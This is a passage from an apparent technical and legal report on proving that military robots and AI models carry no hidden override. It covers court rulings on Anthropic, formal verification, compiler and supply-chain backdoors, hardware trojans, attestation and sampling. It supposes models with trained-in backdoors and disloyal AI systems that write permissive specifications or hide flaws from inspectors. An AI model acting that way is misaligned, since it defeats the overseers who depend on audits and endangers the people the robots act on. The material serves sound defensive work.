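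Testimony and a concession therefore settled the question of access. Lin's ruling doesn't mention any independent engineer examining the department's computers for a hidden connection. The government did mention its own audit of existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, but did not claim to have found any. This is fairly good evidence that there was no hidden connection, because the department was in a good position to look for one and had every reason to reveal it. It is weaker than Ruter's evidence, because Ruter isolated the vehicle and watched what it did.

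The evidence about future versions is even weaker. The department tests each model with prompts that imitate real work and compares its answers with people's answers and earlier baselines. Lin noted that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that such testing would reveal planted vulnerabilities. A court can properly rely on that, since a judge has to decide on the evidence the parties present, but engineers should require more because prompts that resemble ordinary work would probably miss a rare trigger, just as random trials do.

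### Two statutes and two results

Lin was applying section 3252 of Title 10, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering covert acts, and found that openly refusing a contract term is not one. She observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. Some of the department's conduct did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin set the designation aside but left the department free to use another supplier.

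Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute defended the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. That objection applies even if the system has no back door. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will do the work, and it might not if the supplier disapproves.

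Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took a similar view under a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, it voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny recounts that the majority, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, read this law as covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that the person needs no bad motive, and Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

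The majority answered Anthropic's statement about back doors and kill switches by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version. The department, Katsas added, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, a supplier does not need a back door, because it can change the system through updates that the customer will keep accepting. The judges had raised the difficulty of seeing inside the model at the hearing in May, where Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

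Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on how customers use a product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

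On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

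The rulings differ more on the law than on the engineering. The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition she was applying. Neither decision depends on Anthropic being able to interfere with a running copy of Claude, and in both courts the argument moved to the next version. An army buying robots would probably be in the same position. It can build a strong case that the supplier cannot interfere with the version in service by running the controller on its own machines, blocking every connection to the supplier and comparing hashes, but it will have much less evidence about the next version.

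The department could read Anthropic's two restrictions in the contract and choose another supplier, so they were not a hidden override. A hidden override would be a model that the supplier has secretly trained to fail or resist in certain operations, as the government's lawyers later described. Nobody produced evidence that such a version of Claude exists, and the courts did not need to decide how anyone would find one.

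### Why an audit expires

An audit describes a robot's software at the time of inspection. When ordinary code is updated, inspectors with white-box access can compare the two versions and read the lines that changed. This is much harder with a newly trained model, because training can change nearly all of the weights at once and the differences are as hard to interpret as the model itself. If the supplier replaces the whole model with each update, as Anthropic does with Claude, inspectors must examine the new one almost from scratch.

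The risk of a hidden override accumulates with each update, even when every inspection is good. If an army installs an update every two weeks, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing an override that inspectors miss, the probability that at least one gets through in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23 per cent. Real risks will not be independent, since an honest supplier is likely to stay honest and a dishonest one needs only a single update. Even so, inspectors who are confident in one version cannot be equally confident in a year of updates.

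Intruders can also add an override without the supplier's help by breaking into the update server, the signing system or a maintenance laptop. If they do this after an audit, even an accurate audit will not have detected the override. Such break-ins are getting easier. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, compromised a hardened test network unaided in every completed run. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

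Refusing all updates would preserve the audited software, including any flaws the auditors missed. Unitree's customers needed new software to fix the Bluetooth flaw, and an army that refused updates would have had to leave its robots vulnerable or take them out of service. The practical course is to block automatic installation. The army can hold each update until its own inspectors have signed it, try it on a few robots first, and use attestation to check what software the others are running between inspections. This routine will be hardest to follow for urgent security fixes, because attackers can use the flaw while inspectors review the fix.

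## Proving that ordinary program code has no backdoor

Apart from its trained models, a robot runs on ordinary code: the operating system, the programs that handle radio messages, and the logic that decides whether a weapon may fire. This code consists of explicit instructions, so an inspector with white-box access can read it. But a robot may run millions of lines, and a backdoor can take up only one or two. In 2003 someone tried to add two lines to Linux, the open-source operating system, with a single equals sign where a reader would expect a double one. The developers examined those lines closely only because their change-tracking tools had flagged a discrepancy.

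Formal verification can do better than reading the code. It produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Suppose the specification for a weapon release program says that the weapon fires only if the order has a valid signature, has not expired and names a target inside the permitted area. A dishonest programmer adds an exception, so that the weapon also fires whenever a 64-bit number in the message matches a secret value. Testers have no realistic chance of finding that number by trial and error, but a proof has to cover every branch of the program. On the normal branch, the program has just checked the three conditions, so they must hold. On the secret branch, the weapon fires although nothing guarantees a valid signature, so the proof fails there and the inspector finds the backdoor without having to guess the number.

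### What Rice's theorem rules out

No general-purpose backdoor detector can be perfect. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. For any program P, an engineer could build an otherwise harmless robot controller that runs P in isolation and attacks its own commander if P ever finishes. This controller is dangerous exactly when P finishes. A perfect detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

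The theorem still allows a proof about one particular program. Inspectors need to judge only the controller they are offered, and they can refuse to buy it if they can't prove it has no backdoor. They will reject some backdoor-free programs this way, and the supplier will have to rewrite those until a proof succeeds.

Programmers can avoid much of this trouble by writing in a restricted style from the start. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes Ivory, a programming language that leaves out several common features that make programs hard to analyse. For example, every list in Ivory has a fixed length, and a program cannot calculate its own memory addresses. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together.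 An army that wants provable code should therefore ask for it before the supplier starts writing.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It has full control of the computer, and other programs depend on it to keep them apart. A backdoor in a robot's kernel could therefore reach the radio, the trained model and the weapon release logic. seL4 is an open-source kernel of about 10,000 lines in the programming language C, and a team in Australia completed the main proof about it in 2009.

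The specification describes how the kernel should respond to every request a program can make. The proof of functional correctness shows that the C code behaves as specified "and nothing more", in the words of the seL4 project. The proof would fail if the code contained a secret command, absent from the specification, that gave one program control of the others. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code.

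The security proofs concern what programs running on the kernel can do to one another. A program can act on something only if it holds a capability, a token that refers to the thing and grants specific rights over it. Suppose a camera program holds only the right to send messages to a navigation program. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that, under the integrity proof, the camera program can change nothing outside itself except the navigation program's incoming messages and whether that program is waiting for them. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the camera program. Another proof shows that the camera program can never gain more authority than the system's access policy allows. The confidentiality proof shows that a program cannot learn another program's data without permission. This helps protect secret keys, but the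 proof does not cover what a program might infer from timing.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind these proofs. On ARM processors, the proof doesn't cover about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, so people have to review these by hand. It also assumes that the hardware works as described and that nobody has tampered with it, so a backdoor in a chip could defeat the proof. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. The people who configure the system can also make a mistake or plant a backdoor. If they give the camera program write access to the weapon release program, the kernel will allow that access, as specified.

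The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since 2009. Developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code, and other defects in versions that the proofs do not cover, such as some for multicore processors. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its robots use seL4 while shipping an unverified version, so inspectors need to check the exact configuration.

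Whoever writes the specification could put a backdoor there, and the proof would then show that the code correctly implements the backdoor. The specification has to be readable for anyone to notice this, but Fisher and colleagues observe that nobody can state concisely what it means for a kernel to be correct. The security proofs reduce the problem by showing that the long specification enforces a few simpler rules, such as the rule that no program can change another's data without authority. Inspectors can then concentrate on whether those rules are the right ones.

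### Red teams against a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). It hired a red team, professional hackers who test a system by trying to break into it, to attack a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The red team had the source code and design documents.

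Attackers could connect to the original quadcopter in flight, cut off its operator and fly it themselves, according to Fisher and colleagues. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team compromised the original helicopter within an hour, and according to Klein and colleagues, the team could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. The first new version had about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code, and they proved that it would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed.

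In the next phase, seL4 divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments. One held the critical software, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera program. The researchers gave the red team full administrative control of the Linux compartment, as if an attack on the camera had already succeeded. In six weeks the red team destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* says that attackers who got into the camera on an unprotected quadcopter overwrote the encryption keys for the control link and flew the craft back to their own base. It also says the HACMS version withstood hackers at the security conference DEF CON.

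Boeing's engineers made similar changes to the helicopter. In February 2017 it flew itself around hills in Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious software attacked its mission computer from the camera system and from a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. The helicopter's software confined the backdoors without anyone having to find them, and the flight ended safely. The attacks resemble a hidden override because they simulated a corrupt component supplier and a disloyal technician.

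The proofs did not cover the whole vehicle. Cofer and colleagues report that the new technologies ended up controlling all of the quadcopter and most of the helicopter, but much of that code had weaker guarantees than seL4. Writing a program in Ivory rules out common memory errors but does not show that the program does the right thing. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no proof, which the team accepted because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. Klein and colleagues say that the tools could not yet prove the overall system secure.

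The red team had the source code and plenty of time, so its failure is good evidence that the system resists remote attacks. It is weaker evidence that a system has no override planted by its developers, because the HACMS developers were trying to keep the red team out. HACMS also assumed that the hardware was sound and that every command from an authorised user was legitimate. A manufacturer that kept an extra signing key could send orders that passed all the checks, and the proofs would still be valid. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents a further attack model that threatens the HACMS approach. The work has nevertheless moved towards ordinary products. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports an initial integration of seL4 into its mission software for air vehicles.

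### A backdoor that appears in no source code

Inspectors usually read source code, but the robot runs machine code. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code, and a compiler that has been tampered with can add a backdoor. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that this can be done without leaving a trace in any source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, changed a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.

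Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the change. But the compiler was written in the language it translated, so people used the old compiler to build each new one. Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new copy. He could then restore the original source code. The next compiler built from it would still contain the backdoor, and so would the one after that. In a robot, the target could be the weapon release program instead of the login program.

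In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code and ran it in a simulator. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reports that the code was only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Thompson had once let another group at his company copy the backdoored compiler. The group noticed that the compiler grew by a byte each time it compiled itself, and tinkered with it until the backdoor stopped reproducing, possibly without understanding what it was. The extra byte came from a bug that a more careful attacker would have avoided.

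Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Attackers have since targeted programmers' tools in simpler ways. In 2015 they persuaded iPhone app developers to use a doctored copy of Apple's programming software. The security company FireEye estimated that this put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

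### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, independent compiler to check the first. He developed it from an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose an army wants to check its supplier's compiler. The supplier says it built the compiler from a published source file, using an earlier copy of the same compiler. According to that source file, the compiler should translate the instruction "add" as 01. The army also has an independent compiler, which translates "add" as 77.

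1. The army uses the independent compiler to translate the source file. This produces a bridge compiler. Its own machine code is full of 77s, but when it runs it translates "add" as 01, because that is what the source file tells it to do.
2. The army uses the bridge compiler to translate the same source file again. This produces a check copy, whose machine code contains 01s.
3. The army compares the check copy with the supplier's compiler, bit by bit. If the supplier's compiler really matches its source, the two files are identical.

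If the supplier's compiler contains Thompson's backdoor, it has instructions that are not in its source file. The independent compiler presumably does not add those instructions to the bridge compiler, so they do not reach the check copy, and the files differ. In Cox's simulation, an honest compiler produced a copy of 10,724 bytes from the clean source file, while the backdoored compiler produced one of 12,918 bytes from the same file.

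The two original compilers do not have to produce the same machine code. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted. Other programmers later applied it to GNU Mes, a small compiler for building an operating system from source. They got identical files on three Linux-based systems, though Wheeler notes that all three used versions of GCC, which limits how independent the checks were.

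The army still has to trust that the independent compiler does not contain the same backdoor, and that the computer running the test and the program comparing the files give correct results. It can choose these after the supplier has delivered, or write a slow, simple compiler of its own, which would make it hard for an attacker to corrupt them all in advance. The compiler being checked must also give the same output every time for the same input. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to read the source to look for a backdoor there.

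### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build lets anyone turn published source code into exactly the same program file. The army, an ally and a university could each build a robot's software and compare hashes. An intruder who altered the file on the supplier's build computer would then have to make the same change on all the others to avoid detection.

Many programs don't build reproducibly by default. A compiler may write the date, the folder name or the user's name into the finished file, so two builds of the same source code come out different even when nobody has tampered with them. Programmers have to find and remove each variation. Britain's centre for inspecting Huawei's network equipment also had difficulty matching source code to shipped programs. Once a build is reproducible, somebody still has to repeat it, and research!rsc observes that almost nobody checks that downloaded programs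 match their source code, even for open-source systems such as Linux.

Matching files don't rule out a backdoor in the source code or tools that everyone shares. If the army, the ally and the university all use the same backdoored compiler, they will produce the same backdoored file. Diverse double-compiling can detect a backdoored compiler, but neither it nor comparing files helps if an insider puts the backdoor into the source code and the reviewers miss it.

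### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024 an insider came close to placing a backdoor in a large number of the world's servers. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed for more than two years to XZ Utils, a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include, and had become one of its maintainers. Two releases then contained a backdoor that compromised the program administrators use to log in to remote computers.

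The insider split up the backdoor. Patrakov (2024) pointed out in a mailing-list post that most of it was in the public code repository, disguised as files for testing the compression software. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that another part appeared only in the packaged releases, so anyone who read only the public repository would have missed it.

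Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because remote logins were using too much processor time and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He first suspected that someone had tampered with one Linux distributor's copy, then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself. The maintainer had already discussed supposed fixes for the errors on several mailing lists. Freund took those messages as a sign that the maintainer was probably directly involved rather than simply hacked (quoted in Delalande, 2024).

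Open source code helped, since Freund could investigate it without anyone's permission. It had also helped with InterBase, a database program whose developers added an undocumented account with a fixed password in about 1994. The account survived for years while the source code was secret, and outsiders found it within six months of the code's release in 2000. But open review had let the XZ backdoor through, and a better-written one might not have slowed down the logins. An army that relies on outsiders to notice backdoors will catch some but not know how many it has missed.

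Comparing a build from the public collection with a build from the packaged release could have exposed the part of the backdoor that was missing from the collection. The insider could have avoided this by putting everything in the collection, and then everyone would have reproduced the backdoor. A proof that the code meets its specification would have been harder to get around. The specification of a compression tool can be short: unpacking a packed file gives back the original, and the tool changes nothing else. Code that interferes with remote logins does not meet it. A kernel like seL4 could also have kept the compression software in a separate compartment, where it could not touch the login program.

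### What AI does to the cost

Proof has taken too much work for most software. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another 11, plus nine for improving the proof tools. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines for a kernel of about 10,000. At the same rate, proving a million lines of robot software would take about 1,100 person-years. Specialists were also scarce. A 2006 estimate put the number of experts in such methods at under 5,000 worldwide.

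These figures predate AI systems that can write long machine-checked proofs. If AI cut the labour a hundredfold, the million lines would take 11 person-years, which an army could afford. The actual saving for a whole robot is uncertain, because people would still have to decide what the specification should require, check the assumptions about hardware, and get the supplier to rewrite code that is hard to verify. It will therefore probably remain sensible to keep the critical code small, even if proofs become very easy to produce.

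An army can rely on a proof even if the AI that wrote it is secretly loyal to the supplier, because a small, separate program checks every step. The army still has to trust that checker, and its own people have to read the specification, since a disloyal AI could write a specification that permits the backdoor.

AI systems can also search source code and machine code for planted flaws, as Dragon Sector's researchers did by hand with the Polish trains. This may be the quicker method for old software that wasn't designed to be proved correct. People can confirm any backdoor the AI finds, but if it reports none, the army has to trust the AI's skill and honesty. Attackers can also use similar systems to test whether their backdoors escape notice. Using several models from different companies would help, as long as they don't all miss the same flaws.

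Proofs that took less work would also make updates less risky. Inspectors can rerun a proof automatically whenever the code changes, and it will fail if the new version breaks the specification. A tired or hurried reviewer then cannot let through an override that the specification excludes, even after 26 updates in a year.

### Why the proof does not extend to a trained model

A proof needs a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for much of what a trained model does. Engineers can state mathematically that no program may change another's memory without permission. But nobody can give an exact rule, in terms of the brightness of millions of pixels, for which images show an armed person, so engineers train a model to do that task.

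Engineers can prove that the code running the robot's model multiplies and adds the numbers correctly. This proof doesn't rule out a backdoor trained into the weights, because correct code computes whatever the weights specify, including the backdoor.

Proven code can still limit what the model's outputs can make the robot do. In the last phase of HACMS, both aircraft had a verified geofence, a program that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. One possible interlock for a robot is a similar program between the trained model and the weapon. The model could propose a target, but only the proven program would have the capability to fire, and it would first check for a signed order and a permitted location.

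Such a program can check only what it has a rule for. Klein and colleagues note that an attacker who controlled the helicopter's camera system could still send false data to the mission software, so that software has to validate what it receives. The software can reject an impossible position or a malformed message. But if a backdoored model labels an unarmed protester inside the permitted area as an armed attacker, the message will look normal, so the program will have no rule for rejecting it.

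## Hidden circuits and checking each robot against the audited design

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It can undermine even a kernel that engineers have proved correct, and no software update can remove it. It is usually a backdoor and may involve only a handful of logic gates among millions. For example, a trojan in a robot's main processor could let any program write to any part of memory once a particular number arrives by radio. The camera program could then overwrite the weapon release program.

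### Where a trojan can enter

Usually, one company designs a chip and integrates circuit blocks bought from others, and a factory, often abroad, manufactures it. An attacker can insert a trojan at any of these stages but not after the chip is packaged, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST. Someone who ships or repairs robots can still swap a whole chip or circuit board for a doctored one.

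The white paper treats the designer as the most dangerous of these attackers. It rates the threat at 10 if the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. The scale only ranks the threats, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A designer knows which combinations of signals almost never occur and can use one as a trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect.

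### Testing a chip without opening it

Functional testing gives a chip many inputs and compares its outputs with the specification. This works well for finding broken chips, but random tests are no more likely to hit a 64-bit trigger in a circuit than one in software. An attacker is likely to build a trigger from internal signals that rarely change, so testers who have the design can identify those signals and write tests that make them change.

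Armies often lack a design to check their chips against. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 report that about 98 per cent of the microelectronic components in defence applications are off-the-shelf products. Their buyers typically get neither a design file nor a chip known to be clean. *COVERT* therefore studies an open-source processor that works similarly to the one under test. Simulations show which internal events are rare, and a language model writes short programs to cause them. Programs developed on one processor achieved more than 80 per cent trigger coverage for the rarest 5 per cent of events on two others. This helps buyers, but an attacker could design a trigger that requires both a rare event and a secret number, and testers who set off a trigger still have to notice the payload.

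Engineers can also compare a chip's power use and timing with those of a clean chip, since extra gates draw a little current and may delay signals. However, normal variation between chips can hide a small trojan, especially a dormant one. If every available chip has the same trojan, comparing them with one another will not reveal it.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct method is to look at the circuit under a microscope. A processor consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each carry out a simple operation, such as outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. The design file lists the type and position of every cell. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well inspectors could find cells that differed from the file, using four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres.

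Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so the red team altered the design files instead. It made ten changes to each chip's file. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the altered file showed only filler, and in six the chip and the file had different logic cells. The blue team did not know what or where the changes were. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and lined up thousands of images with the design file. A program then checked the filler areas for unexpected logic and compared each logic cell with an example of the same type.

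| Feature size | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. Dirt caused many of them, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single hair could obscure a whole row of cells.

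These results are encouraging, but the areas examined were only about 1 to 2 square millimetres. The processor that runs a robot's trained model may cover several hundred square millimetres and have finer features. Photographing the 28-nanometre chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 15,000 hours, or 20 months, to photograph a chip of 400 square millimetres. Microscopes built for photographing chips would presumably be faster, and inspectors could concentrate on the circuits that control privileges and keys.

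The inspectors also need a design file they can trust. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, so their method can detect only changes made after the design is finished. If the designer put a trojan in the file, the chip will still match the file. To find the trojan, an army would need white-box access to the design and would have to examine it as carefully as source code. A company selling commercial processors may refuse to give that access.

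### What has improved since 2023

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a new method that compares the positions of vias, the vertical metal contacts that show up as bright dots. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original study missed, and reduced false alarms about replaced cells at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres, false alarms rose from 6 to over 5,000 because the program misidentified bright blemishes as vias. They therefore recommend using the old and new methods together.

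They also found that, in all four sets of standard cells, some pairs of cells do different jobs but look almost or exactly the same from the back, a problem that sharper pictures alone are unlikely to solve. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, so one outputs 1 where the other outputs 0. At 28 nanometres, the new method could not tell five pairs apart. The original red team chose its replacements at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose a lookalike.

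Dorschel and colleagues designed trojans for a small open-source processor. Swapping three cells in the 65-nanometre version, or two in the 28-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as having full privileges. Malicious software could then bypass the start-up checks and read secret keys. The researchers did not manufacture these chips. Their trojan has no trigger, so any test in which a program tries something forbidden would expose it. A trojan that activates only under rare conditions would need many more swaps.

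Designers can prevent these swaps by avoiding the nine cell types that make up the five pairs, which increased the 28-nanometre processor's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the avoided cells, but the design would contain no lookalike for it to replace. This defence does not stop a factory from changing the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which may leave the visible layout unchanged. More expensive imaging can reveal some of those changes.

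Designers can also try to arrange a chip so that an attacker has no room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams defended 7-nanometre chip layouts against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, but infrared light can pass through silicon and reveal some of the circuitry without damaging it. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used infrared light to photograph chips inside finished products with a lightly modified digital camera. The images have limited resolution, but they can help rule out sizeable extra circuits. An army could photograph every robot's main chips this way and examine only a sample with an electron microscope.

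### The explosive pagers of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded at the same time. The pagers, and walkie-talkies that exploded the next day, killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in The Times of Israel as *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*. Western security sources told Reuters that the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad led the operation.

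Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners when they arrived in February and apparently found nothing suspicious. Each battery pack contained six grams of plastic explosive and a detonator with no metal parts, both invisible to X-rays. The attackers had also created websites, online shops and forum posts to make the product look genuine to anyone who researched it.

The tampering left physical clues. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the battery pack, so the battery stored far less energy than its 35-gram weight suggested. Hezbollah noticed that the battery drained too quickly but apparently did not consider this a major security problem. Dawn's *Hezbollah handed out pagers hours before blasts, even after checks* (2024) reports that the group was still distributing pagers hours before the explosions, while a sweep of its electronic equipment was under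 way.

An inspector who photographed every chip in those pagers could have missed the explosives in the batteries. Robots have much larger batteries, as well as motors and sealed housings, so inspectors should weigh and measure these parts and open some of them. Hezbollah also had no genuine pager to compare with its own, because the model and its battery did not exist on the ordinary market. An army that buys a custom robot from a single supplier would have the same problem.

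### Checking the robot in the field

Suppose inspectors have approved a design, a software release and a set of weights. The army still has to establish that each robot in service matches them. Secure boot prevents a robot from starting software that the army has not signed, and attestation lets the army check from a distance what has started. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general scheme, which could work like this in a robot:

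1. When the robot powers on, its processor runs a small program in read-only memory.
2. That program checks the army's signature on the next program, the bootloader, and halts if it is invalid. It also records the bootloader's hash where later programs cannot change it.
3. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel does the same for the controller and the file of weights.
4. The army's server sends the robot a new random number.
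5. A security chip signs the recorded hashes and the random number with a secret key that is supposed to stay inside the chip.
6. The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with those of the audited files.
7. If everything matches, the command system gives the robot its mission. Otherwise the army takes it out of service.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing a report made before the software was altered, just as the serial number on an order stops an attacker from reusing an old order. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same protection for an AI system that helps assess grant applications.

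A robot contains several computers, and its radio, cameras and motors may each have their own. Birkholz and colleagues explain that each part of such a machine can produce evidence about itself, and a lead part sends all of it to the server. If the motor controller cannot produce evidence, the army has to inspect it some other way.

The weights of a large model can fill many gigabytes, so hashing them repeatedly would be slow. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the system hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses that hash in all later reports. On its own, this would miss any later change to the weights in memory. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes repeated checks on randomly chosen layers of a language model while it runs on a device. If a check fails, the device resets.

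A correct hash shows what software is installed, but it does not guarantee what the device then computes, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out. With proof of execution, trusted hardware monitors a function while it runs, then signs evidence that the function ran to completion on a particular input and produced a particular output. After a shooting, such a record could help establish whether the audited model selected the target.

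In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose similar evidence for a self-driving car after an accident. Their prototype ran a language model in a protected area of a processor and tied each answer to the hash of an audited model. It would be far too slow for a robot that has to react to people, producing 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. The researchers expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

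### When the signing chip is compromised

An attacker who controls the signing chip can make it sign the approved hashes no matter what software the robot is running, so the server receives a perfect report from a corrupted robot. An attacker who has copied the chip's secret key can produce the report on any computer. One stolen key affects one robot, but a flaw in the chip's design could make reports from the whole fleet untrustworthy.

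Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, and they cite several known attacks on such hardware. They suggest repeating the process on different vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which evidence to trust. An army could likewise put two signing chips from different countries in each robot. This helps if one chip is corrupt, but both may get their hashes from the same main processor. Birkholz and colleagues note that a common type of security chip relies on another component to supply its measurements. A trojan in the main processor could supply the approved hashes to both chips, and both would sign them.

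Inspectors can check a robot without relying on its signing chip by removing its storage and hashing the files on their own computer. This would reveal altered weights, but detecting a processor that misbehaves while running the correct weights requires examining the processor itself.

### Taking 300 robots apart

Because the most thorough inspection destroys the chips, an army can apply it only to a sample. Suppose inspectors randomly choose 300 of 10,000 robots and take them apart. If k of the 10,000 are altered, the probability that none of those is in the sample is

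C(10,000 − k, 300) / C(10,000, 300) ≈ 0.97ᵏ

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The approximation on the right follows from the fact that each altered robot has a 97 per cent chance of not being in the sample.

| Altered robots | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 100 | 95 per cent |
| 1,000 | Almost certain |

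To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 10 altered robots, inspectors would have to take apart about 2,600. All these figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered robot when they open it. If they recognised it only half the time, their chance of detecting tampering in a fleet with 100 altered robots would fall from 95 to about 78 per cent.

Sampling therefore works best against an attacker who needs many robots. If a coup required 10 per cent of the force, the share Davidson thought might be enough, the attacker would have to alter 1,000 robots. A random sample of 300 would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing them all.

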